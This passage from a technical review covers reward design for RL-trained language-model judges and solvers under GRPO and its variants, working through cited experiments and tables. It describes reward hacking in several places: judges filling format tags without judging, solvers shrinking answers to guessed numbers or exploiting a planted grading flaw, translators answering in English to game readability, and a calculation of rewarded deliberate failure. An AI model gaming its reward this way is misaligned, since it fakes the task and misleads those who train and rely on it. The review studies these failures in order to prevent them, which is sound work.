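If the program can't find the verdict to compare with the label, even a well-reasoned judgment gets no reward. *CLEAR* (2026), which trains a model to interpret degraded images, describes its format reward as serving only to prevent degenerate outputs early in GRPO training. A penalty for unreadable outputs also stops an evaluator from producing them to avoid a heavy calibration penalty.

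The accuracy reward already partly enforces the format, since an unreadable verdict usually earns the same 0 as a wrong one. A separate format term may still speed up learning. Researchers would need to compare two evaluators that differ only in this term, on a test that measures shortcuts, to learn whether it also makes the evaluator less reliant on position, length or style.

### Adding a format reward to J1

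Whitehouse and colleagues tested two changes to the reward for their 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. One version received an extra reward for putting its reasoning between tags. Another received a negative reward, instead of zero, for a wrong verdict. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval (205 pairs that test whether answers meet several constraints at once), a judge gets credit for a pair only if its verdict is right with the answers in both orders.

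| Benchmark | Accuracy reward only | With negative reward | With format reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Preference | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |

The format reward lowered five of the six scores, including the one on RM-Bench, the benchmark that tests resistance to style. The sixth, on FollowBenchEval, rose by two pairs. The negative reward gained about ten pairs on JudgeBench but lost about 13 on FollowBenchEval.

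The negative reward should have had almost no effect. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a mix of right and wrong verdicts gets the same advantages whether a wrong one earns 0 or −1, unless the group also contains a third kind of output with a different reward, such as an unreadable verdict. Most of the difference between the first two columns is therefore probably chance variation between training runs. The format reward changed every score except PPE Correctness by less than the negative reward did, so its effect is hard to tell from noise.

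Whitehouse and colleagues discuss the two rewards as separate additions, but their table could also mean that the version trained with the format reward kept the negative reward. If it did, the format reward raised scores by 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 7.3 points on FollowBenchEval.

### Why a learned format stops mattering

An evaluator can collect the whole format reward without judging the answers, by filling the reasoning tags with stock phrases and picking the longer answer. Once every judgment in a group earns the full format reward, that reward cancels out of the advantage and carries no information about quality.

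Models that solve problems show the same pattern. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) found no significant difference between training with and without format rewards. In *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in videos, removing the format reward left the training curves nearly identical, because the starting model already used the tags. *TPRU* (2026), on models that interpret sequences of images, found a marginal drop.

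A format bonus can do harm before the model has learned the layout. Suppose all four verdicts on a pair are wrong, and three of them earn a format bonus of 0.1. Under the accuracy reward alone, the evaluator would learn nothing from this pair. With the bonus, the three correctly formatted verdicts get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so training reinforces three wrong verdicts for their layout. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a solver that collected format points while failing the problem. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, that the risk is greatest on hard problems with an easy format.

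*What Broke & Why* addresses this by making correct format a condition for reward instead of a bonus. A wrong answer then gets the same low score whether or not it is tidy, so format affects the score only when the answer is right.

A pairwise evaluator would need this protection less than a solver does if its samples were independent. Four independent guesses between two answers are all wrong about 6% of the time, while a solver with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all four 66% of the time. But real judges do not guess independently. Raj and colleagues' judge usually chose the same side in every sample, and when that side was wrong, a format bonus would have rewarded wrong answers for being well formatted.

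Conditions can also be too strict. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which studied models that solve maths problems, found that simple added format rewards often worked best. One rule, meant to stop the model from trailing off into gibberish, allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer and caused training to collapse early.

### A format bonus in JudgeLRM

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained pairwise judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters to score two answers from 1 to 10. Their reward is a plain sum:

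R = R_format + r_relation + r_absolute + r_confidence

- R_format is +1 if all the tags are correct and in order, −0.5 if a score is out of range, and −1 for severe layout errors.
- r_relation is +2 if the scores rank the answers as the reference scores do, and −1.5 otherwise.
- r_absolute is +1 if both scores match the reference exactly, 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total, and 0 otherwise.
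- r_confidence is 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the reference.

The last term has little to do with calibration. A judge that always scores one answer 10 and the other 1 gets the 0.2 on every pair it ranks correctly, even when it should be unsure.

A correctly formatted verdict earns at least 3 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, so the format point alone never gives a wrong verdict a positive reward. It can still lead training to favor correctly formatted wrong verdicts over badly formatted ones, as in the example of four wrong answers.

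Chen and colleagues did not test the judge without R_format. When they removed r_absolute and r_confidence together, the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 score on PandaLM, a test set with human labels, fell from 75.05 to 70.36. With ties excluded, F1 fell only from 83.47 to 82.44, which suggests that these two rewards mainly helped the judge recognize ties.

The trained judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 84.5% of pairs, up from 77.1% for its starting model. Its net lean changed direction and grew, from 3.0 points towards the first answer to 4.7 points towards the second, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as more balanced. The share of pairs on which the verdict leaned towards the first answer fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while the share leaning towards the second stayed at about 10%. These figures don't show what the format term contributed, because they compare the trained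 judge with an untrained model.

### A format condition in TIR-Judge

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, present TIR-Judge, an evaluator that can write and run Python code while judging. If a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words, it can count the words instead of estimating. Its reward has three parts, each either met or not:

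- Correctness: the verdict matches the label.
- Format: scores, preferences and code all sit inside the prescribed markers. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, the judge must also reach its verdict without running code.
- Tool use: the code runs without errors, in no more than three calls.

R = 1 if all three hold; 0.1 if the verdict is right but format or tool use fails; 0 if the verdict is wrong

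Training samples eight judgments per prompt. Suppose four are right and follow every format rule, two are right but break a format rule, and two are wrong. Their advantages are +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10, respectively. Training discourages a right verdict in the wrong format almost as strongly as a wrong verdict, but a wrong verdict gains nothing from following the format rules.

Xu, Chen and colleagues compared this formula with one that adds the three parts, using judges with 4 billion parameters. For a judge trained without examples from a stronger model, average pairwise accuracy on PPE Correctness was 76.3% with the original formula and 71.6% with addition. For a judge first trained on such examples, it was 71.3% and 65.6%. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, addition did slightly better for both judges. Both formulas contain the same three parts, so the experiment tests how to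 combine a format term with accuracy but not whether to include one.

Formatting failures were already below 1% in the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, which left little room to improve readability. Xu, Chen and colleagues cite this as evidence that the judge improved through better code and reasoning.

They also checked for shortcuts. On RM-Bench, swapping the order of the answers changed the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8.8 points, and the trained judge's by 0.2. The untrained model was right on 65.8% of pairs when the longer answer was better and on 71.2% when the shorter one was, so it leaned towards short answers. After training, the figures were 80.7% and 79.3%. These results are encouraging for the method as a whole, but they can't be credited to the format term, because the method also changed the data and taught the judge to use code.

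### Removing the format term from an evaluator

*RewardAnything* (2025) reports results with and without a format reward. Its 8-billion-parameter evaluator ranks a list of answers by a principle stated in words, and its training reward gives accuracy a weight of 0.85 and format 0.15. Without the format term, accuracy on the project's own benchmark fell from 81.9% to 78.5%. But "format" here includes a bonus for substantial reasoning and a check that the scores agree with the ranking, so the drop may have little to do with layout. And the benchmark tests how well the evaluator follows principles, not whether it relies on shortcuts.

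*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its benchmark covers 12 biases, including length, confident tone, attractive formatting and position. For most of them, a language model rewrites a pair of answers so that the worse one has the cue and the better one lacks it. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is present.

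They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge in two stages. They first trained it to imitate a small set of reasoned judgments by GPT-4o, then used GRPO to train it on pairs that included wrong answers written to display the cues. The reward was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 for a bad format.

| Training | Accuracy before adding the cue | Accuracy after adding the cue | Right verdicts overturned |
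| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Without the cue-laden wrong answers | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Without the format penalty | 71.7% | 74.6% | 13.6% |
| Full method | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

The format penalty lowered the share of overturned verdicts by 2.8 points, and the cue-laden data lowered it by 9.9. Zhou and colleagues suggest that without the penalty, the judge tends to skip its reasoning. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't measure how much reasoning each judge wrote.

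The 2.8-point difference is too large to be sampling error in a test of about 4,500 pairs, but it could reflect differences between training runs. Taking the first-stage examples from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o changed the result by about as much, from 10.8% to 14.1%.

The accuracy columns also show that adding a misleading cue made the fully trained judge 5.3 points more accurate. A judge that ignored the cue would score about the same with or without it. The judge probably learned to vote against answers with these cues, since in both training and testing the cues mostly appear in the worse answer. If so, part of what the format penalty strengthened may be a new shortcut in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in reward models that had come to penalize length.

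On general benchmarks, the penalty raised scores by 1.8 points on RewardBench and 6.8 on JudgeBench, but lowered them on two others. One of those was RM-Bench, where the score fell by 1.6 points, as it did in J1. So neither study provides evidence that a format term helps a judge disregard style on that benchmark.

### Which shortcuts could a format rule block?

A format rule can block a shortcut only if the shortcut shows in the layout. The clearest example is giving a verdict before any comparison, which a program can prevent by requiring the reasoning to come first. The program could also require a separate passage on each answer, so that the evaluator can't skip one, or a quotation from each, which the program could check against the text. A preference for long answers or a confident tone doesn't show in the layout, so a format rule can't block it. Even when the comparison comes first,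 it may only justify a choice the evaluator has already made.

Several experiments come close to testing the rule that reasoning must come first. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the reasoned examples in the first stage with bare verdicts, the share of overturned verdicts rose from 10.8% to 14.3%. With examples that used Gemini's reasoning, the share was 14.1%, almost the same as with bare verdicts. Turning off the reasoning in *RewardAnything* during judging cut accuracy from 81.9% to 73.9%, which suggests that the evaluator uses the reasoning it writes.

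Asking for more visible deliberation has not helped much. When Whitehouse and colleagues prompted their judge to plan its evaluation before carrying it out, its accuracy on PPE Correctness was 58.9%, compared with 59.2% under the ordinary prompt. Chen and colleagues gave their judge an extra reward of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, and its F1 score on PandaLM fell from 75.05 to 71.34. None of these studies compared the shortcuts of two judges trained identically except that one gave its verdict first and the other gave it last.

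## What does the weight on a term do during training?

The developer sets a term's nominal weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the term's effective weight is its nominal weight divided by that standard deviation, which changes from group to group.

### The same push from a weight of 1 or 0.01

Suppose an evaluator writes eight judgments of one pair and every verdict is wrong, so all eight earn an accuracy reward of 0. One of them also earns an auxiliary reward w, perhaps for correct format. Then:

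Mean = w/8

Standard deviation = w × √(1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 0.33w

Advantage of the rewarded judgment = (w − w/8) / 0.33w = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight cancels out, so the advantage is 2.65 whether w is 1 or 0.01, and the other seven judgments get −0.38 each. The constant ε matters only if w is nearly as small as ε. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove the general rule that if a group contains only two reward values and a share ρ of the outputs earns the higher one, those outputs get an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ), however far apart the two values are.

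*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The rewarded judgment then gets an advantage of 0.875w, or 0.875 for a weight of 1 and 0.00875 for a weight of 0.01.

When a group contains both right and wrong verdicts, the accuracy reward accounts for most of the standard deviation, which keeps the auxiliary term small. The table shows how much a bonus for one judgment raises its advantage above that of another judgment with the same verdict. The bonus goes to a judgment with a right verdict if the group has any.

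| Right verdicts out of eight | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0 or 8 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

A bonus of 0.01 is thus a weak tie-breaker in an evenly split group, and about 150 times stronger in a unanimous one. Unanimous groups include the pairs that the evaluator always gets wrong, and on these the auxiliary term alone determines the update. Most groups were unanimous for Raj and colleagues' judge. The share of unanimous groups also tends to rise during training, which increases the auxiliary term's influence even though the formula stays the same.

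A group in which every response is wrong is somewhat less dangerous for a pairwise evaluator than for a solver. If an evaluator's eight verdicts are all wrong, it chose the same answer every time. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so training has little net effect on how likely that choice is. Training mainly reinforces whatever distinguishes the rewarded judgment from the others, such as its layout or stated confidence. A solver's eight wrong answers may all differ, so a bonus can reinforce one particular wrong answer.

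Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, encountered this effect in a small maths solver. They gave a reward of +1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 for disagreeing, then adjusted the reward of agreeing solutions by at most 0.05 according to statistics of the model's own token probabilities. They note that their coefficient of 0.1 approximately cancels when all the answers agree. The same thing happens with graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which produce about the same advantages after division as 0, 0.5 and 1. In its test on open-ended tasks, replacing the division with a fixed scaling factor made the reward rise faster.

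### A penalty that training ignored

He and colleagues wanted a solver to abstain when it was unsure. The user states a required accuracy p in the prompt, and the solver receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. The reward for a wrong answer is therefore −1 when the user asks for 50% accuracy and −9 for 90%.

An earlier method had used this reward with GRPO, and its solver abstained about equally often whatever the target. He et al. found that most groups contained only one or two distinct reward values, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancelled the size of the penalty. They removed the division and changed how the rewards scale with p. Their 4-billion-parameter solver then abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and on 49% at a target of 90%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about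 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the target again had little effect on how often the solver abstained.

Without the division, large penalties produce large updates. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when the full penalty was used throughout training. Multiplying all rewards by 1 − p kept the penalty below 1, but the solver then failed to distinguish between the targets. The team solved this by starting with the full penalty and gradually shrinking it.

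### How the division distorts calibration

Honest confidence earns the highest average reward under a proper scoring rule, so the rule encourages honesty only if training follows that average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO's division breaks this condition. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a log score to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model's calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%).

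Their task resembles judging, since the model predicts an outcome it can't influence. To see what could happen in an evaluator trained with the Brier score, suppose it is right on 70% of a certain kind of pair. On each pair, it writes three judgments with the same verdict but confidences of 70%, 80% and 90%. The accuracy reward is the same for all three, so it cancels out of the advantage. The table gives each judgment's average advantage over many such pairs.

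| Stated confidence | With division | Without division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | −0.56 | +0.017 |
| 80% | +0.16 | +0.007 |
| 90% | +0.40 | −0.023 |

Dividing each group's penalties by their spread makes training favor a stated confidence of 90% over the calibrated confidence of 70%, which it would favor without the division. The three penalties lie between 0.01 and 0.09 when the verdict is right, and between 0.49 and 0.81 when it is wrong. The division magnifies the small differences relative to the large ones, so wrong verdicts no longer count enough to discourage overconfidence. The weight on the Brier term cancels here too, so changing it would not help.

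Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in the advantages for the Brier score, though they trained models only with the log score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which studies models that forecast events, adds that the distortion can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability between outcomes.

A Brier weight of 1 is safe when training follows the average reward, but the division can restore a solver's incentive to fail on purpose at that weight. For example, a solver might have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and make eight attempts. Seven are honest and state 10% confidence, and the eighth is a deliberate failure with zero confidence. If the honest attempts are independent, all seven are wrong 48% of the time, and the deliberate failure then gets the full advantage of 2.65. Averaged over all outcomes, the deliberate failure's advantage is about +1.1, although an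 honest attempt has the higher average reward. This is a calculation, and the solvers that Damani and colleagues trained at this weight kept their accuracy. Training could reinforce such failures only after a solver produced them by chance.

### Rewards with more spread have more influence

Dr. GRPO restores the meaning of a weight from one group to the next, but not the balance between terms within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that GRPO's advantage follows most closely the reward that varies most. For large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is:

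(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the first has little influence. The formula also holds for Dr. GRPO, because dividing all the rewards in a group by the same number doesn't change their relative influence.

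MO-GRPO scales each reward separately before adding:

A = (R₁ − mean R₁)/std R₁ + … + (R_K − mean R_K)/std R_K

With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two.

The team first tried this on a toy problem with 50 options and three rewards. Each reward measured the value of the chosen option plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, 1 or 0.1, and the second reward was also reduced by a tenth of the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. So high variance can come from noise as well as from real differences in quality.

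They then trained translation models on two rewards, one for faithfulness to the original and one for readability. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The preference column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's.

| Training | Japanese: faithfulness | Japanese: readability | Japanese: preferred | Chinese: outputs not in Chinese |
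| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 68.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% | 70.7% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% | 5.6% |

Readability scores varied more than faithfulness scores, and GRPO optimized for readability until the model stopped translating. The model could score 0.99 for Japanese readability by answering in simple English.

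Besides MO-GRPO's separate scaling, two other changes curbed the exploitation. A large penalty for output in the wrong language cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2%, and GRPO then won 71.5% of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In Japanese, dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured once before training, also prevented the exploitation. Giving each reward a sensible scale seems to matter more than recomputing that scale for every group.

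Equal influence can also be the wrong goal. In a test on general instructions, one reward favored long answers and the other favored answers close to a reference length. With Qwen, MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged (5.55 to 5.51 for quality and 0.42 to 0.44 for length), while GRPO raised quality to 5.81 and lowered the length score to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues regard little change as correct when two objectives conflict. A developer who cares more about one objective would want to give it more weight, but MO-GRPO as tested provides no way to do this. Multiplying a reward by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, so any weight inside the reward cancels out.

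### Scaling first and weighting afterwards

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (*GDPO*; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate scaling but applies the weights afterward. It then standardizes the summed advantages across the whole training batch so that adding rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

They argue that ordinary summing loses information. Suppose a model writes two outputs, each of which can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (The formula used above computes the standard deviation slightly differently and would give −1 and +1.) An output that is better on both counts gets no more credit than one that is better only on format. GDPO gives ±0.71 when the outputs differ on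 one reward and ±1.41 when one output is better on both.

However, one of the paper's examples is wrong. The paper says GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three outputs that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly, so GDPO can't separate these outputs any better than GRPO can.

The figures below compare the methods on the eight wrong judgments. Each figure is the advantage of the one judgment that earns the auxiliary reward, and the GDPO figures are values before the batch step.

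| Method | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| MO-GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| GDPO | 2.65 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

GDPO therefore respects the weight even when accuracy gives no signal, as long as the batch contains other groups in which accuracy varies.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on models that call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, and 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. Without the division, GRPO reached 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training. Another possible cause is that the format reward was too small beside a correctness reward with a range of 6, because it lacked the extra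 influence that the division gives it in groups where correctness is tied.

An independent test found less benefit from GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. The average share of problems solved was nearly identical for GRPO and GDPO at the three smaller sizes (26.0% for both, 35.6% and 35.4%, 43.3% and 43.4%), and GDPO was ahead only at 7 billion parameters (48.9% against 47.3%). Their own method scored higher than both at every model size. It divides the plain weighted sum by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated, but not on how large they are. In the all-wrong group it gives 0.875w, the same as Dr. GRPO.

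*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights objectives implicitly, so conflicting objectives can interfere with each other.

### An easy objective can win at almost any weight

Even when scaling preserves a weight, that weight may not set the priority a developer intends. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths solver with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. They then repeated the experiment with a conditional length reward, which the solver earned only if its answer was also right. Each cell gives the average accuracy on five maths sets, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before this training, average accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of responses were over the limit.

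| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.8 / 0.2 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8 / 1.0 | 68.7 / 0.5 | 70.0 / 14.6 | 70.4 / 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 / 0.9 | 68.6 / 0.5 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 70.8 / 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

Halving the weight on the ordinary length reward changed almost nothing, and even at a quarter of the original weight, only about 2% of responses exceeded the limit. This is because writing less is much easier than solving more problems. The training curves of a smaller solver show that it earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped.

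Under GRPO, weights cancel in all-wrong groups, which probably contributes to this, but GDPO keeps the weight in those groups and shows the same pattern. A likelier general reason is that a model eventually reaches an easy goal even when the weight on it is low, so lowering the weight mostly delays it.

The weight made a difference once the length reward was conditional. Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of long responses from 10.7% to 20.2%, and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Under GDPO, accuracy was higher with the conditional reward than with the ordinary length reward at every weight. At a weight of 1, it rose from 53.1% to 57.7% on the hard AIME problems. At a weight of 0.25, GRPO scored 70.6%, within a point of GDPO, so Liu and colleagues' statement that GRPO fails to turn the looser length limit into better accuracy holds only at a weight of 1.

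The condition works partly because it removes the length reward when every answer is wrong. All the rewards in the group are then 0, so the solver learns nothing from that group. The condition also widens the reward gap between a short right answer and a short wrong one, from 1 point to 2 when the length reward has a weight of 1. The length reward can still dominate when every answer is right, though the solver then has less accuracy to lose.

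### Choosing weights for an evaluator's terms

None of these experiments involved training an evaluator, so applying their results to an evaluator's auxiliary terms is an inference. Those terms differ in spread and difficulty, so the same nominal weight will affect each differently.

Format is easier to learn than the other objectives. In *JudgePanel*, which trained a judge with GDPO, the format reward levelled off after about 50 steps, while the rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion and efficiency kept improving. After that point, when each reward is scaled separately, a single format failure among eight judgments gets −2.65 times the format weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to whatever a model almost always or almost never gets right. For a reward with success rate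 p, a small improvement is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 99%. A low format weight therefore makes sense under GDPO.

A large penalty for format failures can also weaken the training signal for accuracy. Raj and colleagues give +4 for a right verdict and −8 for an unreadable one. If we ignore their other reward terms and assume that training divides by the standard deviation, a right verdict's advantage is 2.02 higher than a wrong one's in a group with four right verdicts and three wrong ones. Adding one unreadable verdict reduces the difference to 1.03, because that one failure accounts for most of the spread in rewards. This matters little once failures are rare, but early in training it could slow down how quickly the evaluator learns to give right verdicts.

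When a group contains both right and wrong verdicts, a calibration term mostly repeats the accuracy reward. At a stated confidence of 80%, the Brier penalty is 0.04 for a right verdict and 0.64 for a wrong one, so the term mainly rewards being right. The training signal about confidence comes from the much smaller differences between judgments with the same verdict. Two right verdicts at 90% and 70% confidence differ by only 0.08 in reward. That becomes a difference of about 0.1 in advantage in a group with five right verdicts and three wrong ones, and a difference of 2 if all eight verdicts are right, with half at each confidence.

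An evaluator trained with GRPO would therefore learn its confidence mainly from unanimous groups, where the weight on the term cancels and the division favors overconfidence. The evidence better supports leaving out the division for a calibration term. The tool-calling result is a reason to also check that the format weight is large enough for the evaluator to learn the layout at all.

A consistency term that requires the right verdict in both orders is unlikely to draw training away from accuracy, because being right in both orders is harder than being right in one. A bonus for giving the same verdict twice, whether or not it is right, is easy to get, and the length experiments suggest that a small weight might not keep an evaluator from learning to do this. Giving the bonus only for right verdicts would remove it from the groups where every verdict is wrong.

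*JudgePanel* adjusts its reward weights during training. At regular intervals, it compares each reward's average with a target. It raises the weight in proportion to the gap when the average is below the target, and lowers it more slowly when the average is above. Every weight stays within set limits. *JudgePanel* reports that this worked better than fixed weights.

The method probably helps by rebalancing the terms that the judge is still learning. The stated reason for it is that fixed weights cannot shift from finished terms to unfinished ones, but a reward that is equal for every judgment in a group already contributes nothing, and GDPO's batch step scales up what remains. One risk is that a reward may stay below its target because it is noisy or the target is out of reach, in which case its weight keeps growing until it hits the upper limit.

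## Should the terms be added, multiplied or made conditional on accuracy?

If the terms are added, an output with the wrong verdict can still receive the auxiliary part of the reward, whatever the weights. *SEVA* (2026) describes an additive reward for a verifier that checks factual claims against sources. An output that gets everything right except the verdict receives 0.55 to 0.70, compared with 1.00 to 1.28 for a perfect one, so the wrong verdict reduces the reward by less than half.

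A developer can instead multiply the terms, or gate the auxiliary term so that it counts only when the verdict is right. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest comparison, using solvers trained on maths and programming problems with the same rewards combined in different ways.

### Why an easy reward can crowd out accuracy

Their theory describes a model that answers one question again and again and has three possible behaviors:

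- The auxiliary behavior always earns the auxiliary reward, and is also right with probability η.
- The primary behavior earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it is right with probability ρ and never earns the auxiliary reward.
- The null behavior earns nothing.

Let f(accuracy, auxiliary) be the combined reward. A rule is symmetric if it treats the two rewards alike, so that either success alone pays the same. The theorem says:

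If f(1,0) = f(0,1) > f(0,0), f(1,1) ≥ f(0,1), η < 1 and ρ < 1, then P(auxiliary behavior) → 1

In words, if the auxiliary reward is easier to earn and either success pays the same, GRPO's average update ends with the auxiliary behavior, wherever training starts. The difference in expected reward explains why:

E(auxiliary) − E(primary) = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the primary behavior is right 91% of the time and the auxiliary behavior 10%. But when the reward terms are simply added, the auxiliary behavior has the higher average reward, 1.10 against 1.01. In a simulation that started with the primary behavior at 45% and the auxiliary at 5%, the primary grew at first, and then the auxiliary replaced it.

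Exact optimization of the sum leads to the same collapse, so it is not specific to GRPO. If accuracy is worth w_P to the developer and the auxiliary property is worth w_A, the collapse does harm when ρw_P > w_A. It is not a failure for a developer who values both equally.

The theory also omits the common case in which an evaluator reliably earns the auxiliary reward while making a serious attempt at the task. For example, an evaluator can write a careful judgment in the required format, and adding the terms gives it a higher reward than a careless judgment in the same format. The theorem therefore applies only to terms that compete with accuracy, which an easily earned term does not necessarily do.

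### What happened in training

Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3 solvers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The solvers earned an auxiliary reward either for responses of fewer than 200 tokens or, through a planted grading flaw, for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems that a solver got right at least once in four attempts.

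| Reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, flaw | 4B, brevity | 4B, flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Accuracy only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 accuracy + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
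| Gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When a brevity reward was added to the other terms with equal weight, responses shrank to nine tokens, enough for a template and a guessed number. The smaller solver, asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, just answered 1, though the correct answer is 4. With the grading flaw, nearly every answer became negative.

The guessing 4B solver still scores higher than the untrained one because responses were limited to 512 tokens. The untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so it presumably often reached the limit before giving an answer. Accuracy-only training is therefore a fairer comparison than the untrained model.

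The same pattern appeared in programming. When the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, the 4B solver's pass@4 was 0.593 with accuracy alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with gating. A second planted flaw rewarded programs that exited within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. Pass@4 was then 0.108 with the sum and 0.585 with gating.

The collapse can also come late in training. A 30-billion-parameter solver trained on the sum of accuracy and the negative-answer flaw matched accuracy-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for accuracy-only training. For the smaller solvers, a weak penalty for drifting from their starting point didn't prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept them from learning.

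### Small weights and the minimum rule

With the grading flaw, training with the 0.9/0.1 weighting remained stable for the 4-billion-parameter solver but collapsed for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Li, Woo and colleagues then tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller solver. Every run collapsed, though later with smaller weights, and ended with almost all answers negative and accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 with the accuracy reward alone.

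They trace this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives the auxiliary reward its full force on the problems that the solver can't yet solve. They calculated the largest safe ratio of auxiliary weight to accuracy weight for two rewards that no response can earn together:

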